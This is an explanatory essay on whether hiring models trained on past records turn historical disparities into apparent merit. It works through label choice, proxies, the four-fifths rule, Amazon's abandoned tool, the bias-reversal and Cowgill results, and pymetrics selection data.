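# Computational inevitability in hiring: do learned models turn past disparities into merit?

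## What is meant by computational inevitability in hiring?

Computational inevitability is a term from the sociology of hiring. The sociologist Jia Xiao (2025) introduced it in *Secondary Bounded Rationality* to mean "the systematic reification of historical disparities as ostensibly meritocratic outcomes". Reifying something means treating a product of history as a plain fact of nature. Historical disparities are differences between groups in past hiring, pay, promotion or credentials, whatever their cause. The Inevitability claim is that hiring systems that learn from unequal outcomes will systematically present past disparities as merit.

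In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells personnel software to employers. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he says that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports the accusation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him. One disputed feature compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits an opening, and a third shows recruiters past applicants to reconsider.

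Workday disputes this account. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two court filings from November 2026 in which the company calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. So it is not settled that a model ever scored Mobley, let alone that his score depended on his race, age or disability.

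### Where software enters, and how it learns

Employers usually fill a job through a series of decisions, which Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, divide into four stages. In sourcing, the employer gathers candidates, and algorithms help determine who sees the advertisement and whose profiles recruiters see. Screening narrows the pool, often with questionnaires, games or recorded video interviews that a program analyses. Selection covers interviews with people, background checks and the offer; some tools estimate what pay a candidate will accept. Evaluation happens after hiring and produces ratings, promotions and dismissals. Records from this stage are used in the early stages of later hiring, for instance in screening tools, which often predict how long a candidate will stay in a job.

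The software seldom makes the decision to hire. In *Help Wanted*, a report for Upturn, a research and advocacy group concerned with technology and civil rights, Rieke and Bogen (2018) examined hiring products and found that they often automate rejection, mostly early in the process.

The usual method behind the predictions is supervised learning. Suppose an insurer has records on 2,000 salespeople it once hired. For each person *i* the records hold some features, *x<sub>i</sub>*: university, previous employers, years of experience, the words of the résumé. They also hold an outcome that the insurer cares about, say whether the first annual review was good. This outcome is the label, *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a good review and 0 otherwise. Training is a search for the weights *w* of a formula *f* that bring its outputs as close as possible to the labels, which means weights that minimise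 the total error

Σ loss( *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*; *w*), *y<sub>i</sub>* )

over all 2,000 people. The insurer then puts a new applicant's features into the formula and gets a score, perhaps 0.71. If the cut-off for an interview is 0.60, a recruiter reads the application. An applicant with 0.55 hears nothing more.

The sum includes the label, which is whatever somebody recorded, but no term for ability. If managers underrated women's work for ten years, those low ratings are in *y*, and a formula that ranked the women by their actual work would fit the records worse. Deleting the column for sex may not help, because other columns may carry the same information as proxies for it. Rieke and Bogen describe an employer that wanted workers who would stay and found that the best predictor was the distance between home and work, which was also strongly correlated with race. At another company, a résumé-screening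 model identified being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as strong signals of success.

Hiring products differ in how much of an employer's own past data they use to build the model. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the websites of 19 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of applicants. Eight disclosed that they built at least some assessments from the client's data. The others tailored a test to the client without using such data, or did not say what they did. These are the vendors' own statements from April 2019, and practices may have changed since.

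Sometimes the label is only a recruiter's approval. Rieke and Bogen describe how employers on the job board ZipRecruiter could give an applicant a thumbs-up. An algorithm then looked for similar people who had not yet applied and prompted them to apply. ZipRecruiter said that one applicant in six normally got a thumbs-up, compared with one in three when the algorithm did the prompting. This rate measured how well applicants matched the taste of the same employers whose choices had trained the algorithm, so it could have doubled whether their taste was good or bad.

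Nobody seems to have a firm count of how many employers score applicants this way. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, but each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features, so that figure is little guide to how many use it for scoring. Fabris and colleagues cite a count of over 250 AI tools for personnel departments, and an average of more than 100 candidates per job posting, which partly explains the demand. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 98% of 300 personnel leaders at US companies said that software and algorithms would help them with that year's layoff decisions, but that figure doesn't cover hiring. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US agency that enforces job-discrimination law, says only that "many workers" now apply through AI screeners. Counting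 is hard partly because outsiders can usually see which main application system an employer uses, but hardly ever which extra tools it has added.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A check for whether a hiring tool favours one group will probably start with the selection rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who get a recommendation, an interview or a job. US regulators adopted a rule of thumb for comparing these rates in 1978. If one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the employer may have to justify the difference.

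In San José State University's *"4/5 Rule" Example*, 100 men and 50 women apply for work, and the employer selects 40 of the men and 30 of the women.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Women | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |

Four-fifths of the women's rate of 0.60 is 0.48, and the men's rate is below that. The process fails the rule to the disadvantage of men, even though the employer picked more men than women. It would have had to pick 48 men to pass.

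A small applicant pool can fail the four-fifths rule by chance, so from here on adverse impact means a gap that breaks the rule and is also statistically significant. The gap in the example meets both conditions. A standard test for two proportions puts it at about 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in fifty. If the employer instead picked 4 of 10 men and 3 of 5 women, the selection rates would be the same as in the example, but the gap would be only 0.7 standard errors, too little to support much of a conclusion.

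Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an employer whose whole hiring process shows adverse impact should check its separate components, and a scoring model would be one of them. The official standing of these guidelines is now weak, though their arithmetic still works as a measurement. A Justice Department opinion of June 2026 concluded that the guidelines were unlawful, and the US government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to them from its own regulations.

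The rule does not measure everything that worries Xiao. A model could select men and women, or Black and white applicants, at equal rates and still pick the people in each group who went to the right universities. Some vendors do aim to meet the rule (three of the 19 that Raghavan and colleagues reviewed named it on their websites). Xiao objects that equal selection rates do not change which signals were chosen at the start.

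### Xiao's account

The theory starts with those signals. Xiao takes one idea from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that dominant groups use cultural and social capital, along with money, to hold on to opportunities. Cultural capital includes prestigious degrees and the approved way of speaking, and social capital is knowing useful people. The other idea, bounded rationality, comes from Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions. Simon held that people have limited information and limited capacity to process it, so they rely on rules of thumb and settle for an option that is good enough.

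Xiao argues that software, despite its great computing power, has "secondary bounded rationality" because it inherits limits from people. One limit is technical, since a model cannot weigh a capability that nobody has turned into a feature. The other is historical, since the model learns from records shaped by earlier choices and privileges.

On this account, advantage becomes merit in three stages. First, social and cultural capital turns into signals that a computer can count, with much lost along the way: keywords in a résumé, the name of a university, the number of referrals, a position in a professional network. A referral count will miss how useful an employer may find someone whose acquaintances link several separate communities, and a résumé scanner may mark down African American Vernacular English as unprofessional. Next, training gives weight to whichever signals correlate with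 the label. Finally, the organisation, which has too many applicants and too little time, treats the score as a safe way to reduce risk, unaware that the signals reflect privilege rather than potential. Xiao calls the resulting cycle self-reinforcing, meaning that it keeps or widens the initial gap.

According to Xiao, bias can enter training when a firm collects its data, when it builds features from them, when it chooses the target, and when the learning procedure minimises error against that target. Bias from the choice of target is the hardest to correct, because careful record-keeping does not fix it. Suppose an employer wants people who will stay, and women in its records have left sooner. A model that predicts length of stay will then rank women lower, and its predictions may be perfectly accurate. Whether the ranking wrongly treats a historical disparity as merit depends on whether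 staying is merit, which more data cannot determine.

Xiao's paper is theoretical and reports no new data. Its evidence comes from other people's work, including the case of Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, and not all of that work is about hiring decisions. For example, Gupta and Ranjan found that language models assigned 72.45% of the professional roles they generated to graduates of elite universities, compared with 8.56% in real data. But the models were generating roles, not choosing among applicants, so the result shows an association that could affect hiring but doesn't show that it has. The three stages are best read as a hypothesis about a mechanism, and each link still needs testing.

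### Five claims in one

The Inevitability claim packs together several statements that call for different kinds of evidence:

1. Past inequality is encoded in the data, in the features or the label or both.
2. Models reproduce it, so that new applicants from groups that did badly in the records get lower scores as a result.
3. The outputs feed later data. This is a feedback loop: a system's decisions change the data or the people that its later decisions depend on.
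4. People take the outputs for merit. Legitimation is the word for this, and it means making an unequal outcome appear fair or deserved to those who decide, apply or look on.
5. None of this can be avoided.

It is close to a truism that data encode inequality wherever groups have fared differently, but the other parts of computational inevitability need not follow. An employer might train a model once on biased ratings and never update it, so the model reproduces the old pattern but does not learn from its own choices. Recruiters might also distrust a biased model's scores and hire against them, so the model confers no legitimacy. Evidence of biased scores is therefore not evidence of a loop, and neither kind of evidence shows what recruiters or applicants believe.

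A model can also reproduce a disparity without making it worse. The alternative to a model is usually a recruiter, and Raghavan and colleagues point to decades of experiments in which employers discriminated against women and ethnic minorities, with little sign of improvement over 25 years. A model that copied half of a firm's past bias would still reproduce inequality, but it would treat applicants more fairly than the people it replaced. Rieke and Bogen, who are critical of the industry, say that vendors' promise to reduce personal prejudice deserves consideration. Fabris and colleagues consider it an open question whether algorithmic hiring can be less biased than the low-tech alternatives, and which kinds can.

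The word "inevitability" is in some tension with the last part of Xiao's paper, which proposes remedies. Xiao says developers should test whether a score changes when they alter a privileged signal such as an elite degree, and should keep adjusting the weight of features with a biased history. Employers should audit their tools for social and cultural privilege and involve marginalised groups in the design. Governments should require impact assessments and openness about training data. Xiao also cites an audit of a screening tool from the company pymetrics, which by Xiao's account found less demographic bias with no loss of accuracy in selection. If that is right, at least some of the reproduction of past disparities is avoidable.

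A literal reading would thus make the paper contradict itself. Two milder readings fit the text better. Xiao writes that even the most advanced algorithms "tend to" reproduce existing inequalities, which is a claim about what happens when nobody intervenes. Xiao also writes of turning historical inequalities into "computational inevitabilities", which may mean that an outcome comes to look inevitable once a calculation has produced it, whether or not it was. The first reading is about models and the second is about the people who read their output, so a study could support one without bearing on the other.

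Earlier writers mostly stated the idea conditionally. Rieke and Bogen concluded in 2018 that bias will arise in predictive hiring tools "by default" unless someone takes active measures against it. A year later, Raghavan and colleagues warned that assessments risk codifying inequalities behind a "veneer of objectivity", and noted that the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa had already argued against subjective targets such as "cultural fit". Xiao mainly adds a sociological explanation of why the signals that are easiest to compute are so often the ones that privileged applicants already have.

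## What does a model learn from biased hiring records?

Records from the same biased recruiters can produce a model that disfavours a group or one that favours it, depending on which outcome the employer picks as the label. Knowing that the recruiters were biased is therefore not enough to predict what a model will learn from their records.

Suppose two groups, A and B, each send an employer 1,000 applications. In each group, 300 applicants are able to do the job well and 700 are not. The recruiters are biased against B. From A they hire 80% of the able applicants and 5% of the others, or 240 + 35 = 275 people. From B they hire 40% of the able applicants and 1% of the others, or 120 + 7 = 127 people. The employer then trains a model on these records. For simplicity, the model's only feature is the applicant's group, so each applicant's score is the average label in that group.

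### One set of recruiters, four labels

The easiest label to collect is "was hired". A model trained on this label gives members of A a score of 27.5% and members of B a score of 12.7%, so its scores reproduce the recruiters' bias in full.

An employer might prefer to predict performance. The label is then "proved able", and only the people it hired have one. Of A's 275 hires, 240 (87.3%) proved able, compared with 120 of B's 127 (94.5%), so the model now favours B. This happens because the recruiters held B to a higher standard. Able applicants were 16 times as likely as the others to be hired in A, and 40 times as likely in B. So few weak applicants from B were hired that B's hires look excellent as a group.

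But someone has to judge which hires proved able. If supervisors overlook 20% of B's able hires, B's figure drops to 96 out of 127, or 75.6%, and the model favours A again. B's advantage already disappears when they overlook about 8%.

A fourth possibility can arise without the employer deliberately choosing it. If its database has one column for success, with a zero for everyone who never got the job, the label is "hired and proved able", and the scores are 24.0% for A and 12.0% for B.

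| Label | Training data | Score for A | Score for B | Group favoured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was hired | All 2,000 applicants | 27.5% | 12.7% | A |
| Proved able | The 402 hires | 87.3% | 94.5% | B |
| Rated able by biased supervisors | The 402 hires | 87.3% | 75.6% | A |
| Hired and proved able | All 2,000 applicants | 24.0% | 12.0% | A |

The true figure is 30% in both groups. None of the four models recovers it, and none of the four gaps, including the one that favours B, reflects a difference in ability. The models trained on hires also produce estimates that are far too high for both groups, because outcomes exist only for people the recruiters had already picked, a problem known as selective labels.

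Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, warned the US agency that enforces job-discrimination law about the choice of label. Employers who want "good" candidates have to define "good" in measurable terms. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and each one may affect protected groups differently. Raghavan and colleagues found that when vendors build on a client's own data, the client generally chooses the outcome, such as performance reviews, sales figures or length of stay. They also doubt that a clean label exists, because nobody can define an objective measure of a good employee, let alone collect data on one. If they're right, the second row of the table is an ideal, and employers who predict performance usually fall between it and the third.

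### Biased ratings

Label bias usually refers to errors in labels that differ by group. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) gives the example of performance reviews, which for some groups are both noisier as a measure of how good an employee is and skewed toward the negative.

Label bias is hard to detect from the data alone. In the example, a score of 75.6% for B exactly predicts the ratings supervisors will give, so testing the model against those ratings will reveal no error. In Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas describe such a model as valid at predicting a biased outcome. A fairness check that uses the biased ratings as its standard has the same weakness.

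Another common worry is that the records include too few people from disadvantaged groups. Barocas and Selbst pointed out in 2015 that an employer who has discriminated will have few examples of successful employees from the groups it turned away. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared this problem with label bias by altering the training portions of seven public datasets. To create underrepresentation, they deleted members of the disadvantaged group, in the extreme case all of them. To create label bias, they changed some of that group's good outcomes to bad ones. They also made it easier or harder to infer group membership from the remaining features. Then they tested models trained on this data against unaltered data. Underrepresentation did less harm than the field usually assumes, while label bias combined with proxies could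 do far more.

Their datasets cover income, employment status, credit, crime and medical images, and none records a hiring decision. Still, the result fits the arithmetic. Every percentage in the table would be the same if B had sent 100 applications instead of 1,000 and recruiters had treated them as before.

### Features that are less informative for some groups

Disparities can arise even when the labels are perfect. Suppose the employer knows which of the 2,000 applicants are able and trains a model on those labels. The model's only feature is whether an applicant has a degree from a well-known university. In group A, 200 of the 300 able applicants have such a degree, as do 70 of the other 700. Members of group B seldom go to these universities, so only 60 of their 300 able applicants have the degree, along with 70 of the other 700.

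Of the 400 people with the degree, 260 are able, so the model gives all 400 a score of 65%. Everyone else gets 21%. If the employer interviews the high scorers, it will see 270 people from A and 130 from B, and miss 100 able applicants from A and 240 from B. The gap arises because the degree identifies able applicants much better in A than in B, even though no recruiter or supervisor in this version has judged anyone unfairly.

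Barocas and Selbst call this a problem of granularity. An employer could identify B's able applicants with more detailed information, but that costs money, while a university's name comes free with the résumé. They are also hopeful, because some companies had already made employers' workforces more diverse by using new sources of data to find skilled people whom employers miss when they rely on credentials.

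Selection rates don't always reveal the problem. Raghavan and Barocas imagine a model that predicts perfectly for one group and no better than chance for another. It could recommend the same share of each group, and so pass the four-fifths rule, while sending the employer well-chosen people from one group and random people from the other. They warn that this sets people up to fail and lends support to the stereotypes behind past discrimination. Adjusting the model won't fix this, because it lacks the information to predict well for the second group.

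### Proxies

So far, the model in the example has had the applicant's group as an input, which vendors typically avoid. We now remove that column and assume that 200 of B's 1,000 applicants list something found only on résumés from B, such as membership of a society for B students. These 200 are as able as the rest of B, and the recruiters treated them no differently from the rest of B.

When the label is "was hired", the average is 12.7% for the society's members and 20.9% for the other 1,800 applicants, who include everyone in group A. The model therefore gives membership a weight of −8.2 percentage points. If the employer had kept the group column, the model would have given belonging to group B a weight of −14.8 points and membership a weight of zero, because membership made no difference within B. The model penalizes membership only because it is the best remaining evidence of an applicant's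 group.

Here too, the label determines whether the model gives the same society a bonus or a penalty. A model trained to predict which of the 402 hires "proved able" gives it a bonus of 5.3 points. If the biased supervisors supply the ratings, the model gives it a penalty of 8.5 points.

In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) trained models to infer applicants' self-reported gender from 709,000 résumés sent to IT firms, and found a significant amount of gendered information in them. They then gradually deleted the words that most revealed gender. This removed much of the information, but past a certain point their screening model performed worse. Standard methods for removing gender from language models' internal representations did not hide it effectively.

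In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured how much of a bias gets through by this route. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated those scores as the truth and then added an artificial bias, raising men's scores by *b* points on average and lowering women's by the same amount. They used a standard tool to turn the documents into text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Although they left gender out of the features, a model could infer it from the embeddings. Given a randomly chosen man and woman, it could tell which was which 99.6% of the time.

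To find the bias of a scoring model, they made a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and similar cues, and took the average difference in score. When the artificial bias depends only on gender, they proved that

bias of the model = bias of a model trained on the true scores + 2*b* × *d*

where *d* is how much more likely the male version is than the female version to belong to a man, judging by the embedding. If the features held no trace of gender, *d* would be 0 and none of the added bias would get through. In their data *d* was 0.912, so about nine-tenths of it did. With *b* at 2.5 points, a programme that admitted the top fifth by predicted score would have admitted practically no women. The bias was synthetic and the setting was admissions, but long free-text documents are also what résumé screeners work with.

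### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case of a model penalising a proxy comes from Amazon. Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that a team at the company began building programs in 2014 to score applicants from one to five stars. The Reuters report relied on five people familiar with the effort. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, which learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

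By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models' ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but they could still have discriminated in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all manner of jobs, and Dastin's sources described its results as almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

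The Amazon case has become the standard illustration of biased data producing a biased model. It may well be one, but Dastin never states what the label was. The models learned from résumés submitted to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men. If the models compared successful with unsuccessful applicants, that imbalance alone would not make them penalise the word "women's". If Amazon had hired women and men at the same rate, the word would not have lowered a résumé's score on that account, however few women applied. It would have lowered the score if Amazon had hired women at a lower rate, or if the models had no unsuccessful applicants to compare with and scored résumés by their resemblance to a typical past one, since the word would have been rare among past résumés.

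The ACLU, a US civil-liberties organisation, took the second view that week. It wrote that if software looks for résumés like those of the existing engineers, reproducing the demographics of the workforce is "virtually guaranteed". That fairly describes a system built to find similar résumés, but Dastin's report does not show that Amazon built one.

Islev and colleagues suggest a different cause, omitted variables. If recruiters had judged everyone fairly on some relevant experience that more men than women had, but the models had no feature for it, the word "women's" would act as a proxy for lacking that experience and take a negative weight. Women who did have the experience would then lose points they deserved. Something like this seems to have happened in their data, in the opposite direction. A model trained on the unaltered admissions scores rated the male versions of applications 0.67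 points lower than the female versions. The difference almost vanished with a broader set of features that included more about students' past performance.

No one outside Amazon knows how large the penalty was, or whether it kept anyone from being hired. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but the company did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations. Retellings have also added some details. The Brookings paper says that a tool "supposedly built" by Amazon favored lacrosse players, but that claim does not appear in Dastin's report.

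ERE's *Why is Amazon encouraging recruiters to resign* (2022) describes a leaked memo about a later Amazon system called Automated Applicant Evaluation. Amazon now says publicly that it uses machine learning in initial screening to assess how well candidates fit a role. It says candidates who reach an interview this way are 24% more likely to get a positive result from the first round, but it does not break that figure down by sex or race.

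### When the bias reverses

The second row of the worked example, where biased recruiters produce a model that favours the people they discriminate against, illustrates a general result. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) tests the assumption that algorithms trained on biased decisions must inherit the bias. The paper develops most of its argument using police searches, then shows that it also applies to hiring.

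A manager considers an applicant with recorded characteristics *X*, such as education, and other characteristics *U* that the manager notices but nobody records, such as how the person came across in conversation. *R* is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and *Y* is how productive the applicant would be. The manager hires when

E[*Y* | *X*, *U*, *R*] ≥ *c* + *τR*

The left side is the manager's best estimate of productivity. The hiring threshold is *c* for most people and *c* + *τ* for the disadvantaged group, so *τ* measures the bias. A data scientist later trains a model on the people the manager hired, using *X* and *R* but not *U*.

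The result depends on three conditions. Outcomes must exist only for people the manager selected. The manager must hold the group to a higher bar, as if hiring from it carried an extra cost (economists call this taste-based discrimination). And *U* must contain information about productivity. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the recorded outcome is free of bias and that the data scientist does not correct for the selection.

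Under these conditions, the model's prediction for a person with characteristics *x* in group *r* is

*μ*(*x*, *r*) + E[*U*\* | *U*\* ≥ *T*]

Here *μ*(*x*, *r*) is the true average for such people, *U*\* is the amount by which the manager's private information raises or lowers the estimate, and *T* is how high *U*\* must be for the person to be hired. The second term makes predictions too high for everyone, since the manager hires people who made a good impression. A more biased manager has a larger *τ*, which raises *T* only for the disadvantaged group. People from that group then need a higher *U*\* to be hired, so the average among those hired rises, and so does the model's prediction for the whole group. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

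They also proved that reversal fails for two other labels, shown in the first and fourth rows of the table. If the data scientist predicts the manager's decision, or counts every rejected applicant as a failure, then more bias in the manager means lower predictions for the group. This is because the bias affects the label, whereas in the reversal case it affects only who is in the data.

Economists don't agree that all discrimination takes the form of a higher bar, and Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes or less accurate judgements about one group may lead to different conclusions. Two changes to the worked example show that the result depends on the form of discrimination, even when recruiters miss the same 60% of B's able applicants. In the first, recruiters throw away half of B's applications unread and treat the rest exactly like A's. They hire 40% of B's able applicants and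 2.5% of the others, so 87.3% of B's hires are able, the same as in A, and nothing reverses. In the second, recruiters are worse at recognising ability in B, and hire 40% of the able applicants and 5% of the others. Only 77.4% of B's hires are able, and the model favours A even though the label is perfectly accurate.

Leaving out the group column doesn't have a consistent effect either. If other features reveal the group completely, Rambachan and Roth show that reversal still occurs, so proxies can benefit a group. If those features reveal it only partly, the gap between the groups may widen or narrow.

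"Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom" tests its theory on records of more than 350,000 police searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. It treats the officers' stated reasons for a stop as information only they had, and simulates increasingly biased officers by removing some of the searches. As the simulated bias against African Americans grew, a model trained on whether searches found contraband ranked fewer African Americans in the riskier half. Models that predicted whether someone would be searched, or would be searched and found with contraband, ranked more of them there. The theory held in realistic data, but the bias was simulated, and nobody seems to have shown the reversal in an employer's own records.

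Hiring data may often lack the label needed for the reversal case. Rambachan and Roth cite several papers noting that hiring algorithms commonly use the human decision as their label, and the thumbs-up on ZipRecruiter is a label of that kind. Vendors that use clients' performance data are closer to the reversal case, but only if the performance reviews are fair.

### Inconsistent recruiters

The economist Bo Cowgill describes another way a model can improve on the recruiters whose decisions it learns from. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill 2020) starts with a recruiter who must choose one of two candidates to interview. The better candidate would pass with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> and the other with a lower probability *p*<sub>0</sub>. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker candidate but also inconsistent, swayed by things like mood or the weather, and so picks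 the better candidate a fraction *q* of the time, where *q* is at most half.

An engineer then trains an algorithm on a label that is one for applicants who were interviewed and passed, and zero for everyone else. Over many rounds, the better type averages *q* × *p*<sub>1</sub> on this label, and the weaker type averages (1 − *q*) × *p*<sub>0</sub>. The algorithm always picks the type with the higher average.

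Suppose the pass rates are 60% for the better type and 20% for the other. If the recruiter picks the better type 30% of the time, the averages are 0.18 for the better type and 0.14 for the other, and the algorithm will pick the better type every time. If the recruiter picks the better type only 20% of the time, the averages are 0.12 and 0.16, and the algorithm will never pick it. The algorithm is then worse than the biased recruiter it learned from, because it removes the lapses that let good candidates through. The turning point is *q* = *p*<sub>0</sub> / (*p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>), here 25%. Above it, the recruiter's lapses produce enough successes for the algorithm to favor the better type.

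When the two types differ greatly, a little inconsistency is enough to expose the difference, but with closer pass rates of 30% and 20%, the recruiter would have to choose correctly 40% of the time. Even a helpful algorithm will underrate the better type. For example, averages of 0.18 and 0.14 suggest a small advantage where the true one is threefold. Cowgill shows that this error disappears only if the recruiter picks at random. Engineers may also choose the wrong projects, because models fit the records of consistent, biased recruiters very well and fit noisy records badly, although there is more to learn from the noisy ones. If the people who grade the interviews are sufficiently biased too, no amount of inconsistency in selection will help.

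Rambachan and Roth proved that bias carries over with this label, while Cowgill's more optimistic result addresses a different question. Rambachan and Roth ask whether a more biased recruiter produces a less favourable model, and in Cowgill's set-up the answer is also yes. Cowgill asks whether the model does better than the recruiter, which it can even when it has inherited some of the bias. The assumptions do conflict, though, because reversal requires recruiters to act on private information that predicts performance, while Cowgill requires their unrecorded reasons to be pure noise.

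Cowgill then tested an algorithm of this kind at a large company that was hiring software engineers. It had learned to predict whether a candidate would get an offer, using several hundred thousand applications from a four-year period. For roughly a year it scored every incoming application, about 40,000 in all, and gave around 800 candidates at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these candidates, chosen at random, got an interview automatically, and the other half went to the company's human screeners as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

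On their own, the screeners interviewed about half of the algorithm's picks. Automatic interviews added another 30 percentage points, and the remaining 20% or so had withdrawn. The extra 30% were candidates whom the algorithm approved and the screeners would have rejected. They passed their interviews 37% of the time. Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners approved. They accepted about 87% of their offers, some 15% above the control group's average. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. The algorithm also led the company to hire more women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious universities and people without a referral.

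Screeners who knew the algorithm's choice agreed with it 85% of the time, excluding withdrawn applications, compared with 60% when they judged independently. Adding their own ratings to the algorithm's score did not improve predictions of who would pass.

These are striking results for an algorithm whose designers made no attempt to correct for bias. However, they come from one job at one site, and the March 2020 paper is unfinished. Some comparisons read "X%", the number of candidates the screeners chose is marked "TODO", and the section on the role of noise is empty. The empty section matters most here, because Cowgill says in the introduction that the strongest gains came from candidates whom recruiters had treated inconsistently, but the paper doesn't give the analysis. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model trained on human decisions can beat the humans at finding people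 who pass, but much weaker evidence about why. Cowgill's CV still listed the study as a working paper in November 2023 (Cowgill, 2023).

Cowgill's experiment also found that an algorithm's weights were a poor guide to whom it helped, and often had the opposite sign from its effect. A model may deduct points for inexperience and still get more inexperienced people hired, if recruiters had been deducting even more. Amazon's models penalised the word "women's", but Dastin's report doesn't compare this with how Amazon's recruiters treated the same résumés, so it doesn't show whether the models were harder on women than the recruiters were.

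### "Bias in, bias out"

The saying "bias in, bias out" is not always true. A model trained on biased recruiters' hiring records can favour the group they held back. Conversely, Rambachan and Roth point out that if recruiters had deliberately set a lower bar for a group, a model trained on how the people they hired performed could penalise that group.

The saying may be too mild a warning about models that predict the hiring decision. In the worked example, the recruiters still hired 127 people from B. If the employer fills 402 places from the next 2,000 applicants in order of the model's score, with "was hired" as the label, all 402 will come from A. The scores are no more biased than the recruiters were, but ranking by score leaves applicants from B with no chance of being hired, where before they had a lower chance. Real models have more features and would seldom be so extreme, though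 the admissions simulation by Islev and colleagues came close.

The Inevitability claim therefore holds only under certain conditions, some of which an employer can check. It can find out whether its label is a decision or an outcome, and it can have several recruiters judge the same résumés to see how consistent they are. It is much harder to learn whether supervisors' ratings are fair, or whether recruiters held one group to a higher bar or merely judged its members inaccurately, because that takes a measure of ability that came from neither the supervisors nor the recruiters. Researchers face the same difficulty. Islev and colleagues added their bias by hand, Rambachan and Roth simulated theirs, and Cowgill observed real recruiters but not the true ability of the candidates whom both the recruiters and the algorithm rejected.

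## What disparities appear in hiring systems in use?

Outsiders can rarely examine the decisions of a commercial hiring tool. The largest set of decisions they have obtained shows modest racial gaps overall and wide ones in some jobs. In most experiments that compare automated screening with recruiters, automation narrows the gaps or leaves them unchanged. Both findings can be true, since a tool may recommend Black applicants less often than White applicants but still more often than the recruiters it replaced did.

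### How pymetrics trained its models

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The vendor provided the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

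Pymetrics has applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a client, it uses the game records of at least 50 of the client's employees who already do the job as positive examples, and random profiles from its own database as negative examples. The client influences the model mainly by choosing which employees to include. Each applicant gets a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. The models recommended 58.2% of applicants for the average position.

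The training label therefore records whether a person holds this job at this firm. The model learns nothing about the people the firm turned away, and job performance matters only if the firm picks its best workers as examples. The ACLU suspected Amazon of building a system to find people like its existing staff. Whether or not Amazon did, pymetrics built such a system, and it is the clearest known case of using a current workforce to define who is suitable.

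Suppose that 60% of a firm's employees play one of the games cautiously, compared with 30% of the random profiles. If the model gives the two sets equal weight and uses only this feature, a cautious player scores 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67, and anyone else scores 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.70) = 0.36. The model recommends every cautious player and nobody else. The scores would be the same whether caution helps in the job or the firm's managers have always liked cautious people. If 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants play cautiously, those are also their selection rates. The ratio of the two rates is 0.75, which breaks the four-fifths rule, although the model is not given applicants' race.

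### Pooled rates and single jobs

Researchers at pymetrics compared selection rates across all the company's applications and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues later pooled the data and found a similar result. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

The guidelines, however, are meant for one employer filling one job, and pooling many jobs can hide a gap in any of them. Imagine a vendor that screens for two jobs:

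| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse worker | 440 of 800 (55%) | 440 of 800 (55%) | 1.00 |
| Analyst | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 0.93 |

The vendor passes comfortably on the pooled figures, but the analyst model fails by a gap of four standard errors. This failure doesn't show in the pooled figures because they include so many warehouse applicants.

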